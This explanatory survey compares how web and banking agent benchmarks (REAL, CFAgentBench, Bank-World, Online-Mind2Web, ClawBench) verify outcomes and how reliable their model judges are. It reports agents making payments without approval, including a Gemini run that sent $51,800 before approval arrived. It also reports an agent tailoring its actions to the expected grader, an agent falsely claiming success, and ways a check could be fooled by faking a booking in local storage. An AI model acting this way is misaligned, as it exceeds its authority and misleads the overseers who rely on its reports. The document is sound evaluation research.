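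In one task, the agent must book "the last place I stayed in London with 4.5+ stars" for December 12 to 14, which requires finding the place among the user's past trips. The agent must also message the host about the booking and mention the earlier stay.

A program can easily check the listing and dates by comparing the new booking with the expected values. It can also confirm that a new message went to the right host, but exact matching can't determine whether the message mentions the earlier stay, since agents will word it differently. If the check required only that a message exist, "Hello" would pass. REAL's judge doesn't solve this problem, because it reads the agent's final reply and not the messages stored on the site. Giving the judge the stored message would be a simple fix.

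The designers also have to decide what the request means. If the user's latest London stay had 4.2 stars, "the last place" could mean an earlier stay with a higher rating, or the request could be impossible to fulfill. Because Garg and colleagues control the data, they can give the user a history in which only one reading makes sense.

Checking the difference catches errors that agents fail to notice. On the Amazon copy, an agent that should buy two items may add only one to the cart, check out and conclude that it has finished. The stored order contains one item, so the run fails.

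This design is vulnerable because it keeps the evidence in a browser the agent controls. REAL lets agents run their own code inside the page, so an agent could write a booking into local storage without using the booking form. A check that reads only local storage would accept the fake booking. Garg and colleagues verify leaderboard entries by hand, which might catch this, but keeping the records on a server would be safer.

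The program's verdicts may also be less accurate than the judge's. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used REAL's model judge for all 112 tasks on the grounds that it was more accurate than the storage check. One possible reason is that exact matching rejects equivalent values, as it did in WebArena.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 41%, among the models that Garg and colleagues ran with their own agent software. People passed 96% of the tasks when given three minutes for each. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a database entry on the benchmark, lists a score of 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have surpassed that. The entry covers 233 items, compared with 112 in the test by Garg and colleagues, so the two scores may not be comparable.

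### Comparing the complete state in OpenApps

REAL's list of expected values can miss a harmful change that nobody thought to list. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that buys the requested flight but also submits the user's card details to a third party. A check for the flight alone would pass this agent.

OpenApps has six small applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Their contents fit in short text files, so the evaluator can compare everything with a single target state, as τ-bench does with its database. The comparison covers only these six applications. An agent that sent the card details through the messenger would fail, because the new message would change the state, but one that sent them to an outside website would leave the state unchanged and pass.

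Requiring a single target end state works well for OpenApps because most of its 15 tasks are as simple as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. It would work badly for the London booking because every agent would write a different message to the host.

*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) uses six simulated websites, including a railway ticket service and an airline. Its evaluator checks that particular database records exist, are absent or hold the right values. It also checks that nothing else has changed, but only when the task implies that nothing else should. Each site comes in five languages, including Bengali and Amharic, with the same booking references and date format in all of them, so the same check works for every language.

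### One transfer under three checks

Payments need stricter checks than most tasks, because a wrong payment can look right in several ways. Suppose the 50-dollar transfer to Dana Reyes comes from a small company's account and needs a manager's approval. The account holds 400 dollars, and its saved payees include both Dana Reyes and Dan Reyes. An evaluator could use any of these checks:

- **Balance:** the company's account has fallen to 350 dollars.
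- **Payee and amount:** the records contain a 50-dollar transfer to Dana Reyes.
- **Full check:** the records contain exactly one new transfer, for 50 dollars to Dana Reyes. A manager approved that payee and amount before the transfer, and nothing else has changed except the balance and the approval record.

| What the agent does | Balance | Payee and amount | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Dana $50 after approval | Pass | Pass | Pass |
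| Pays Dan $50 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Pays Dana $30 and Dan $20 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Pays Dana $50 twice | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Pays Dana $50 before the manager approves | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Pays Dana $50 when the manager approved $40 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Pays Dana $50 after approval and deletes another payee | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The balance check passes five of the six wrong runs, and the payee check passes four. The balance check catches the duplicate payment, but the payee check misses it because it requires only one matching transfer. Replacing the balance check with the payee check would therefore fix some errors and introduce another.

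The full check also requires the system to store the time, payee and amount of each approval, so that the evaluator can tell whether permission came before the payment. The check can fail a correct run if the bank charges a fee or a subscription payment leaves the account during the run. Designers of a simulation know about every automatic change and can exempt it, but on a real account they would have to work out which changes the agent caused.

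Some incorrect runs would pass even the full check. For example, an agent could get the manager's approval by lying about what the payment was for.

### When even the correct payment fails: CFAgentBench

Some companies may not want an agent to send money at all. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tests agents on construction companies' finance work, using 35 simulated applications for accounting, payroll, banking, email and similar work. It has 1,014 task descriptions, but Srivastava had turned only 54 into runnable tests by June 2026, and the main results cover 40 of those.

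Each task has a list of expected changes and a list of forbidden ones. In one example, the agent must record a $101,700 change to a building project. It has to decide whether the customer is paying for extra work or the company is only moving costs around. This change is an internal transfer, so the agent is expected to create a pending record that doesn't change the contract's value. It is forbidden to approve the record or raise the contract's value.

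The two lists don't cover every unwanted change. The agent is told that any unrequested change fails the task, but the published check for updating a cost forecast covers only the new forecast and whether the agent's reply mentions it. An agent that also changed another project's forecast would apparently pass.

In 278 of the task descriptions, and 26 of the 40 tasks in the main results, the work leads up to a restricted step such as making a payment, releasing payroll or filing a government form. The agent must prepare this step and leave it for a person to approve. It fails if it initiates a payment, even if the payment is correct. Srivastava reasons that a finance department has one person prepare a payment and another approve it, and should keep doing so however capable the software becomes.

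The simulated bank never carries out a restricted payment. It records the agent's request, marks it as not executed and replies that the payment is awaiting approval. The balance stays the same whether or not the agent tried to pay, so the evaluator has to check the request log for an attempt.

The paper gives conflicting rules for that log. Its main text says that a request matching the intended payment passes if the system only holds it for approval. But the published grading procedure fails any request to a restricted tool, even a single request for the right payment. The agent's instructions warn of this stricter rule, so the results probably follow it. Srivastava also reports that no model executed a forbidden payment, but the tools can't execute one, so this is little evidence of how often models tried.

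The test measures restraint and careful preparation, and Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't show whether an agent could complete a bank transfer. An agent that does nothing scores zero on all 40 tasks, because each one also requires some work. The best of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed 67% of its attempts but passed all five attempts on only 38% of the tasks. All three are older open-weight models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

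### Fifty tasks at two simulated banks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark released in October 2026, lets agents move money and checks whether they had permission. Its 50 tasks, set at two simulated banks, include paying suppliers, settling loans and dividing assets among business partners. Agents have to find the relevant facts in account records, contracts and emails, then make the payments and update the records.

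Half the tasks consist of a single request. In the other half, the agent works with Marcus Tan, a simulated bank manager who provides information, changes instructions and approves or refuses payments. Grok 4.7 writes Tan's messages, while a separate controller chooses which information or instruction he gives.

Four models attempted every task eight times, for 1,600 runs in total. Programs checked the records, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged requirements that called for interpretation, such as whether an explanation was accurate. Agents could earn partial credit, but failing a mandatory requirement reduced the score to zero. An agent fully passed a task only if it met every requirement that applied.

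| Model | Single-request tasks: full passes | Passed all 8 times | Tasks with Tan: full passes | Passed all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |

Overall, 41% of runs passed. Sol's lead over Grok on single-request tasks was the only difference in pass rates too large to attribute to chance. Sol was also more consistent than Grok on the 25 tasks with Tan. It passed 14 at least once and five every time, while Grok passed 22 at least once but none every time.

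On single-request tasks, agents reached an acceptable decision in 574 runs but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them (30%). An evaluator that graded only the decision would have missed those failures.

### The right total in the wrong hands

In one task, the agent divides a partnership's assets among Ava, Ben and Cora, who own 40%, 35% and 25%. The assets are $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities that the partners have already received, and a $275 debt that someone still owes and that now belongs to Ava. Together they are worth $59,275. Ava has already received $7,000 in securities, so her cash payment should be:

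0.40 × $59,275 − $7,000 − $275 = $16,435.

In 15 of the 32 runs, the agent left the $275 debt out of the calculation.

| Partner | Correct payment | Payment in the 15 failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 | +$165.00 |
| Ben | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 | −$96.25 |
| Cora | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 | −$68.75 |
| Total | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 | $0.00 |

A check on the total alone would have passed all 32 runs. Rupawalla's check compares each partner's payment, so it failed 15 of them, all eight by Gemini and seven of the eight by Grok. Opus and Sol got the payments right every time.

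Comparing individual records can be too strict when an agent can reach the same result in several ways. Another task requires the agent to credit a customer for two returns after subtracting $344.20 in fees. The agent may post the reduced credits, or post the full credits and charge the fees separately. The check adds up the credits and charges, so it accepts either method. In 27 of 32 runs, the agent subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again.

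Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which agents needed approval to make large payments or waive fees. Agents took such actions in 255 runs, and in 41 of those runs (16%) the agent had no matching approval at the time.

| Model | Runs with such an action | Runs without matching approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 |

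In one of these runs, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 and then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It requested approval for the larger amount, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The approval arrived about three minutes later. Anyone who checked the final records without comparing the times would find the correct transfer and a matching approval.

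The 41 cases vary in seriousness. In five of them, Sol paid off a truck loan with the correct amount, $33,953.34, but the approval was for $33,973.81. Many banks might not object to a payment $20.47 below the approved figure, but Rupawalla counts these cases as failures because the approval was for an exact sum.

Some permissions don't appear in the bank's records. To test the grading of the truck task, Rupawalla constructed a run in which the agent correctly guessed that the customer wanted to keep $6,000 for payroll, before the customer had said so. The run passed every programmed check and failed only because the model judge also checked whether the agent had received the instruction.

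### How well the Bank-World grading holds up

Rupawalla tested the grading with a reference solution for each task, and all of them earn full marks. An agent that does nothing would earn no credit on 45 tasks and at most partial credit on the other five. Rupawalla also made 141 changes to correct solutions, such as leaving out a payment, repeating it or changing its amount by one cent. The programmed checks caught 120, and the simulated bank rejected eight duplicate payments. Six of the other 13 left out actions that only the model judge assesses. In the remaining seven, other evidence still satisfied the check.

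These tests are good evidence that the programs catch simple payment errors, but the evidence for the model judge is weaker. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same runs and agreed with Sol on about 97% of the individual judgments, with a kappa of 0.86 for single-request tasks and 0.88 for the others. But two models can make the same mistake, and the runs they graded included their own. For almost all of the tasks with Tan, the judges also received shortened records of the agent's tool use. Rupawalla doesn't report a comparison with independent human verdicts, so the rates of false passes and false fails are unknown. Outsiders can't easily measure these rates because the tasks and run records are private.

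The strictness of the checks also affects the pass rate. In an equipment-financing task, 31 of 32 runs replaced a note, losing its statement that supporting documents were already attached. The published scores imply that 17 of those runs met every other requirement. A bank might reasonably want to keep that record, but losing it is far less serious than paying the wrong person.

An agent may also change its behavior to suit the check it expects. During development, Gemini considered crediting a customer $204 in one payment, but split the payment because it decided that the evaluator "must see two DEPOSIT transactions". Both methods were acceptable, but if one had been wrong, the agent's guess about the grading could have changed the result.

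### What the simulations leave out

Simulated services make payments safe and easy to inspect, partly by removing obstacles. Garg and colleagues log the agent in beforehand, leave out CAPTCHAs, and fix prices, availability and dates. A real bank may ask for a code from the customer's phone, as in the scam trial, or block an unusual payment. An agent with a perfect score on a simulated site may never have faced either obstacle.

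A simulation may also leave out the delays and reversals of real payments, though designers can include such events if they think of them. In one Bank-World task, a customer's check bounces after the agent starts preparing to release the collateral for a loan, and the agent must withdraw that work. REAL can simulate slow responses and failed bookings. These features test whether an agent can handle particular problems, but they don't show how often those problems occur at a real bank.

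Real websites also change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks on live websites had expired within a year. A frozen copy avoids this problem, but its scores don't show how an agent would cope with a redesign. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticizes REAL for offering only one fixed version of each task, without systematic changes to the design or data.

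Changing an application's appearance and content can greatly affect an agent's success rate. Ullrich and colleagues varied both in their six applications while keeping the tasks the same, and the average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63%. Some of the variations were deliberately awkward, with misleading descriptions or hard-to-read fonts, so ordinary redesigns would probably have a smaller effect.

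Researchers could measure how much a simulation distorts the results by running the same tasks on the simulated applications and on test versions of the real software. Srivastava plans to do this with three of the products that CFAgentBench imitates, but hadn't yet built the test versions when the benchmark came out.

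## Judging runs on live websites from screenshots: Online-Mind2Web

Airlines and shops won't give researchers access to their databases, so researchers usually have to infer the end state on a live website from the agent's trajectory, mainly the screenshots and the list of actions. People are slow at this, so researchers often use a model judge instead.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested both methods on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

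### What the agents had to do

Many of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks with recorded human demonstrations. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated demonstrations. An agent can't be judged reliably by comparing its actions with an outdated demonstration, but it may still be able to do the task, so the share of impossible tasks was probably lower than 47%.

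The new benchmark has 167 of the original tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones. It leaves out ambiguous requests and websites whose bot protection keeps agents from finishing. Typical tasks are calculating a FedEx shipping rate or browsing used Audis made before 2015, cheapest first.

Each run started on the website named in the task, and the agents were told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run from the task description, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. The judges passed 61.3% of the runs by OpenAI's Operator and 56.3% of those by Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7. Four other agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%.

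Those scores date from early 2025 and are now out of date. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because three of the four weaker agents had a limit of 25 steps and the fourth, Claude Computer Use 3.7, had 50. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. An agent that worked the same way under a 25-step limit would have run out of steps on the hard tasks, which take a person at least 11.

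### Why scores on WebVoyager were higher

Developers had been reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark covering 15 live websites. WebVoyager's tasks were easier, which explained part of the difference. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer without using the website any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

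WebVoyager's model judge also inflated the scores, because it reads the agent's final message along with the screenshots. A judge that relies on that message will pass a run in which the agent wrongly reports success. In one Online-Mind2Web run, for example, the agent Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It reported that it had found some, but its list included cars in Wisconsin and California.

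Xue and colleagues don't measure how much each cause contributed, but later results from Rosset and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They ran two agents on both benchmarks and rescored the runs with their own stricter model judge.

| Agent | WebVoyager, original judge | WebVoyager, stricter judge | Online-Mind2Web, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 48.6% |
| Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 15.8% |

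Changing the judge lowered GPT-5's score by about 20 percentage points and lowered the score of Fara-7B, a much smaller model, by about 37. Changing the tasks then lowered each score by another 22 points. The original, more lenient judge helped the weaker agent more, presumably because a weaker agent fails more often, which gives the judge more chances to pass a failure by mistake.

On runs that people had also labeled, the stricter judge marked about three in ten of the real successes as failures, so the drop of 20 or 37 points probably overstates how lenient the original judge was.

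### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue and colleagues built their own model judge, WebJudge, which is not given the agent's final message. It works in three steps. Suppose the task is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB and sort them by price, highest first.

1. **Key points.** A model lists the requirements that the task states: used cars, the make, the range of years and the sort order. It must not add any of its own.
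2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

On this task, Operator set the years to 2001–2012. The run fails because WebJudge's instructions require a filter to match the requested range exactly. The instructions give this error, with the same years, as an example of a failure. Xue and colleagues therefore seem to have written them partly with these tasks in mind, and WebJudge may be less accurate on tasks its designers haven't seen.

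Some of the rules grade how the agent completes the task as well as the result. If a task asks for the "cheapest" item, the agent generally has to use the site's sort function, unless the page already displays every item. An agent that types all the requirements into a search box fails, since the search can't guarantee that every result meets them. These rules fail agents that guess correctly by luck, but they could also fail an agent that reads every listing and correctly picks the cheapest.

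That problem grows as agents gain ways of working that screenshots don't capture. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller explains that Browser Use's newer agent writes code to extract data from pages. A judge that has only screenshots may treat the extracted data as invented because it never appeared on screen.

Ignoring the final message is also a problem when the user wants an answer. One task asks for the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways, and an agent could open the right page, report the wrong weight and still pass. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that runs the leaderboard, tells developers to leave out everything the agent wrote because it causes false passes. This makes sense for a test of navigation, but it leaves wrong answers undetected. Rosset and colleagues' judge reads the final answer and gives the screenshots precedence where the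 two conflict.

WebJudge needs a model call for every screenshot, and Operator's runs often had more than 100. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to rate the screenshots, so the larger model handles only the key points and the verdict.

### How often WebJudge agrees with people

| Agent | Success rate, people | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini | Agreement with people, o4-mini |
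|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average, and success rates based on its judgments differed from those based on people's by an average of 3.8 percentage points. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 78.7% of runs with the same model, and a judge that looks only at the last screenshot agreed on 79.5%. Both of these judges got worse as Operator's runs got longer, WebVoyager's because it had too many screenshots to take in and the last-screenshot judge because it missed everything before the end.

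A small gap in success rate can hide many wrong verdicts. The success rates that WebJudge and people gave SeeAct differ by only 0.7 points, or two runs out of 300. But 85.3% agreement means they disagreed on 44 runs, so WebJudge must have passed 21 runs that people failed and failed 23 that people passed. The kappa for SeeAct works out to about 0.65.

*StructAgent* (2026) publishes the same kind of breakdown for a judge modeled on WebJudge. On 150 runs, the judge made 7 false passes and 14 false fails, which gives 86% agreement and a gap of 4.7 points. The paper's "false positive" rate of 4.7% is a share of all 150 runs, not of the failures or the passes.

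WebJudge scored all six agents higher than people did when it used GPT-4o, and lower when it used o4-mini.

Rosset and colleagues got much worse results from WebJudge when they tested it on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B. Its verdicts matched the human labels on only 64% of them. The published error rates imply that WebJudge passed 51 runs, a success rate of 48%, while people passed 17, or 16%. Of WebJudge's 51 passes, 36 were false.

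Fara-7B's many failures gave the judge more chances to pass a run wrongly, but the judge also passed a higher share of them, 40% compared with about 10% for SeeAct (implied by the figures in the table). Different human grading standards may explain some of the gap. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, a run fails if the agent causes unrequested side effects or makes claims without evidence, but small deviations such as rounding a price are allowed.

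The human labels aren't fully reliable either. After the reviewers had judged the runs, Rosset and colleagues showed them the stricter judge's reasoning, and the reviewers reversed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewers had missed real failures. That is plausible with so many screenshots to read, but some reviewers may also have changed correct verdicts because the written explanation sounded confident.

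WebJudge still makes errors with a stronger model. On another 140 runs, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2 cut the share of failed runs that WebJudge marked as successful from 22% to 7%, but raised the share of successful runs that it marked as failed from 33% to 57%. Rosset and colleagues' own judge, also using GPT-5.2, marked 1% of failed runs as successful and 32% of successful runs as failed. It writes its criteria before seeing the run, so that the agent's actions don't influence them, and picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately.

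### Rules and model judges on the same runs

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, including WebArena. Experts labeled the runs whether or not the scripts had passed them, so the labels can show how often scripts pass bad runs, which the audits of recorded failures couldn't. Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench and compared the results with those of the five benchmarks' own rules.

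| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% |

The rules had the highest precision but missed 44% of the real successes. An agent can easily fail a rule by wording a correct answer differently, but it seldom produces the expected text or state by accident. The effect on a score follows from the two measures:

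reported success rate / true success rate = recall / precision.

The rules report about two-thirds as many successes as the experts do (55.9% recall divided by 83.8% precision, or 0.67). For WebJudge with GPT-4o the ratio is 0.97, because its false passes nearly offset its false fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on WebArena show the same pattern. Experts passed 55.1% of its runs, the rules passed 30.8%, and WebJudge with GPT-4o passed 52.6%.

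The better evaluator therefore depends on the purpose. WebJudge with GPT-4o is better for estimating a success rate on these runs. The rules or the o4-mini version would be safer for picking out successful runs to train another agent, since that agent would learn a mistake from each false pass. Xue and colleagues' results also show why evaluators need to be checked again on each benchmark, because WebJudge gave more accurate success rates with o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web but with GPT-4o here.

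The rules did best on WorkArena, as they had in Dong and colleagues' audit. The rules passed no failed runs there and identified 91.9% of the successful ones, compared with 54.1% for WebJudge with o4-mini.

On WebArena, experts rejected 21% of the runs that the rules had passed. If the same share held in Gan and colleagues' review, about 40 of the 192 unchecked passes were false, and their corrected score was further from the truth than the original. This estimate is rough because the agents were different and the experts' labels are open to dispute. Two experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

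### Newer scores on a changing set of tasks

Human reviewers now pass nearly every run by the best agents, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists Hark's agent, Handoff, at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%, a difference of one task in 300. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* also ranked Hark first in August 2026.

Careerflow, the benchmark's official human evaluator, has several reviewers judge each run. It charges the company that built the agent $3,500 for the full set, or about $12 a run. Careerflow says it has no stake in the outcome, but readers would have more reason to trust the scores if it published the evidence behind each verdict.

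Other high scores come from the developers' own evaluations. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4. According to Müller, it published neither its judge nor the results for each task. Müller claims 97% for Browser Use's agent, using a judge that Browser Use built and aligned with human verdicts. Browser Use released its results and judgments, so outsiders can check them.

Lists that compile other people's results can give different scores for the same agent. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists an agent from TinyFish at 90.0%, while Müller lists it at 81%.

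Steel.dev also lists two scores each for four agents from 2025, which allow another test of WebJudge.

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The gaps range from 4 to 14 points and go in both directions. Claude 4.5 ranks last in the human evaluation but second under WebJudge. The two rankings were close in Xue and colleagues' study, but there the top two agents were far ahead of the rest. The scores here come from Yutori, which makes Navigator. According to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025), an outside company, Halluminate, did the human evaluation.

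The software around a model affects its score at least as much as the judge does. On Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 42.3% with one agent program and 32.0% with another. WebJudge passed 62.0% of the runs by Rosset and colleagues' GPT-5 agent.

The research team also revised 49 of the 300 tasks between April 2025 and January 2026, three of them twice, according to the update log on *Online-Mind2Web*'s Hugging Face page. The largest batch, in November 2025, was 36 tasks that had stopped working or involved websites with CAPTCHAs.

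The team tries to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length, but tasks with the same number of steps may still differ in difficulty. Operator's 61.3% and Handoff's 97.67% therefore come from partly different sets of tasks, although replacing a sixth of the tasks can't explain a gap of 36 points. An agent that runs the original list today would fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to its ability. Müller attributes Browser Use's few remaining failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed.

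### What the screenshots leave out

Screenshots don't show whether the server stored a change, so the false success pages that Yin and colleagues put on their test sites would fool WebJudge. They could also fool the human reviewers, who worked from the same screenshots. As with the agreement reported for WebSP-Eval's panel of models, the 85.7% figure measures only how often the judge and people interpret a recording the same way.

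Judging from screenshots is less of a problem for Online-Mind2Web than it would be for a test of payments. When the task is to browse used cars with certain filters, the page of filtered results is the end state, and a screenshot can show it. But high accuracy on tasks like this is weak evidence that a judge could verify a booking, because the result of a booking is a record on the company's server.

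Screenshots may also miss evidence on the page itself. SeeAct and Agent-E capture the full length of each page, but Browser Use, Claude Computer Use and Operator capture only the part visible on screen. If a checkout page adds travel insurance below the visible area and one of the last three agents never scrolls down, reviewers won't see the insurance.

WebJudge can also discard a screenshot that shows a side effect. It rates screenshots by their relevance to the key points, which come only from the task description. If the agent accidentally adds a second item to the cart, the screenshot that shows it may get a low rating and be left out of the final step, though the list of actions might still reveal the mistake. Rosset and colleagues deal with this by separately searching the whole run for unrequested changes, such as an added warranty.

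Reviewers in *EvoWeb* had to open the live application to judge 39 of 300 test runs, and all the navigation errors they found were in those 39. The runs that are hardest to judge from screenshots may therefore also be the most likely to contain errors.

Network requests can provide some of the information that screenshots miss. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes NavEval, a judge that also examines the requests a page sends, which helps it determine whether a search or filter took effect. NavEval agreed with people on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests may not account for the whole improvement. Requests also can't confirm what the server stored.

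### Letting the judge inspect the result

A model judge could instead gather evidence itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using 516 labeled runs on 155 tasks that involved web research, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and document tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the end state. The judge could then open files, query the database or click through the document before giving its verdict.

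They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Judge | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Access raised both scores by about 13 points. GPT-5 mini gained most on office documents, between 18 points (spreadsheets) and 31 points (presentations), and only 2 points on databases. This may be because an agent working on a database gets a written reply to each command, so the recording already contains much of the evidence, while a few screenshots of a long presentation contain much less.

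The scores with access are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passes every run gets an F1 of about 67 when half the runs are successes (50% precision and 100% recall). The researchers aimed for an even split of successes and failures in the file and database tasks, and GPT-5 mini scored 67.3 on databases even with access.

Access doesn't make up for every weakness in a model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without access, higher than GPT-5 mini with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it had more turns to investigate, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help either model. Thinking longer doesn't help a judge find an error if it is looking at the wrong file.

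*VeriCUA* (2026) uses a second agent, a probe, to collect new screenshots for each criterion after the run. If the probe returns no screenshot, the judge uses the latest ones from the original run. This is reasonable when the probe gets lost, but the judge then relies on the same evidence that needed checking.

Neither approach adapts easily to purchases on a live website. *AJ-Bench* leaves out shopping and travel tasks because prices and pages change too quickly. Its method of recreating the end state would also be unsafe there, since repeating the actions of a successful booking would book the room again. A judge could sign in to the user's account after the run and look for the reservation, but it would need the password and would have to avoid changing anything. It could also check the booking only after the user had paid.

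## Stopping the final request on live websites: ClawBench

*ClawBench* lets agents work on real websites but blocks the one request that would place the order or submit the application, so it can test purchases without paying for them. Its 153 tasks cover 144 live platforms and include ordering groceries, booking a dog walker and applying for a job. Each task would change something on the site if the request went through.

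Because the request never reaches the website, there is no order or booking to inspect. The evaluator has to use the blocked request and a recording of the run to judge whether the agent was about to complete the task correctly.

### From a person's run to a verdict

For each task, a person first goes through the steps in the same recorded browser and identifies the request that would commit the action. The researchers save a template of that request, specifying its address pattern, method (usually POST, which browsers use to submit forms) and required fields. During an agent's run, software attached to the browser compares outgoing requests with the template and blocks the one that matches, while letting page loads, searches and logins through.

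One task is to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four one-hour options and invite four people. Moving through the calendar week by week was too slow, so Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view. It entered the four times, created an account and submitted the poll. The software blocked the submission, and the run passed. After a match, the software also saves the request, shuts down the agent and stops recording, according to the project's guide to *ClawBench*.

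The agent acts for an invented user, Alex Green, and receives a personal profile, a résumé and a new email address. It has 30 minutes, but the run ends early if the agent does nothing for five minutes.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares the agent's run with the person's. It can use video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages, its browser actions and the blocked request, if there is one. The agent may take different steps as long as its final request is equivalent.

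The researchers excluded several kinds of task:

- lookups that change nothing
- websites that were unavailable or restricted to certain regions
- paid subscriptions
- real payments that the software couldn't safely block
- mandatory identity checks, such as a code sent to a phone or a government ID
- changes to account settings that the software couldn't contain
- tasks with more than one irreversible step

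The last exclusion rules out a lot of ordinary errands. Moving a trip, for example, may mean cancelling one reservation and making another.

Some of the remaining tasks don't fit the method. One is to create a Trello board with three lists and five cards. The template matches the request that creates the board, so the run should end before the agent can add any cards. Another is to set up a monthly coffee delivery, which looks like the kind of paid subscription the researchers meant to exclude.

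### Eight models and a change of agent software

The researchers ran eight models with the same agent software, OpenClaw. The project later used different software, Hermes, to test some of them on the same tasks under the original grading rules.

| Model | Passes with OpenClaw | Success rate with OpenClaw | Success rate with Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 of 153 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
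| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% | – |
| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% | – |

The pass counts were calculated from the published percentages. With OpenClaw, 68 of the tasks were not passed by any model, and no task was passed by every model. With Hermes, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 61.4%. Newer models have superseded all the models tested.

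GPT-5.4's score nearly quadrupled when the software changed. It sent no web requests in at least half of its OpenClaw runs, and it ended 85 of the 153 runs itself. The 6.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 can use a website.

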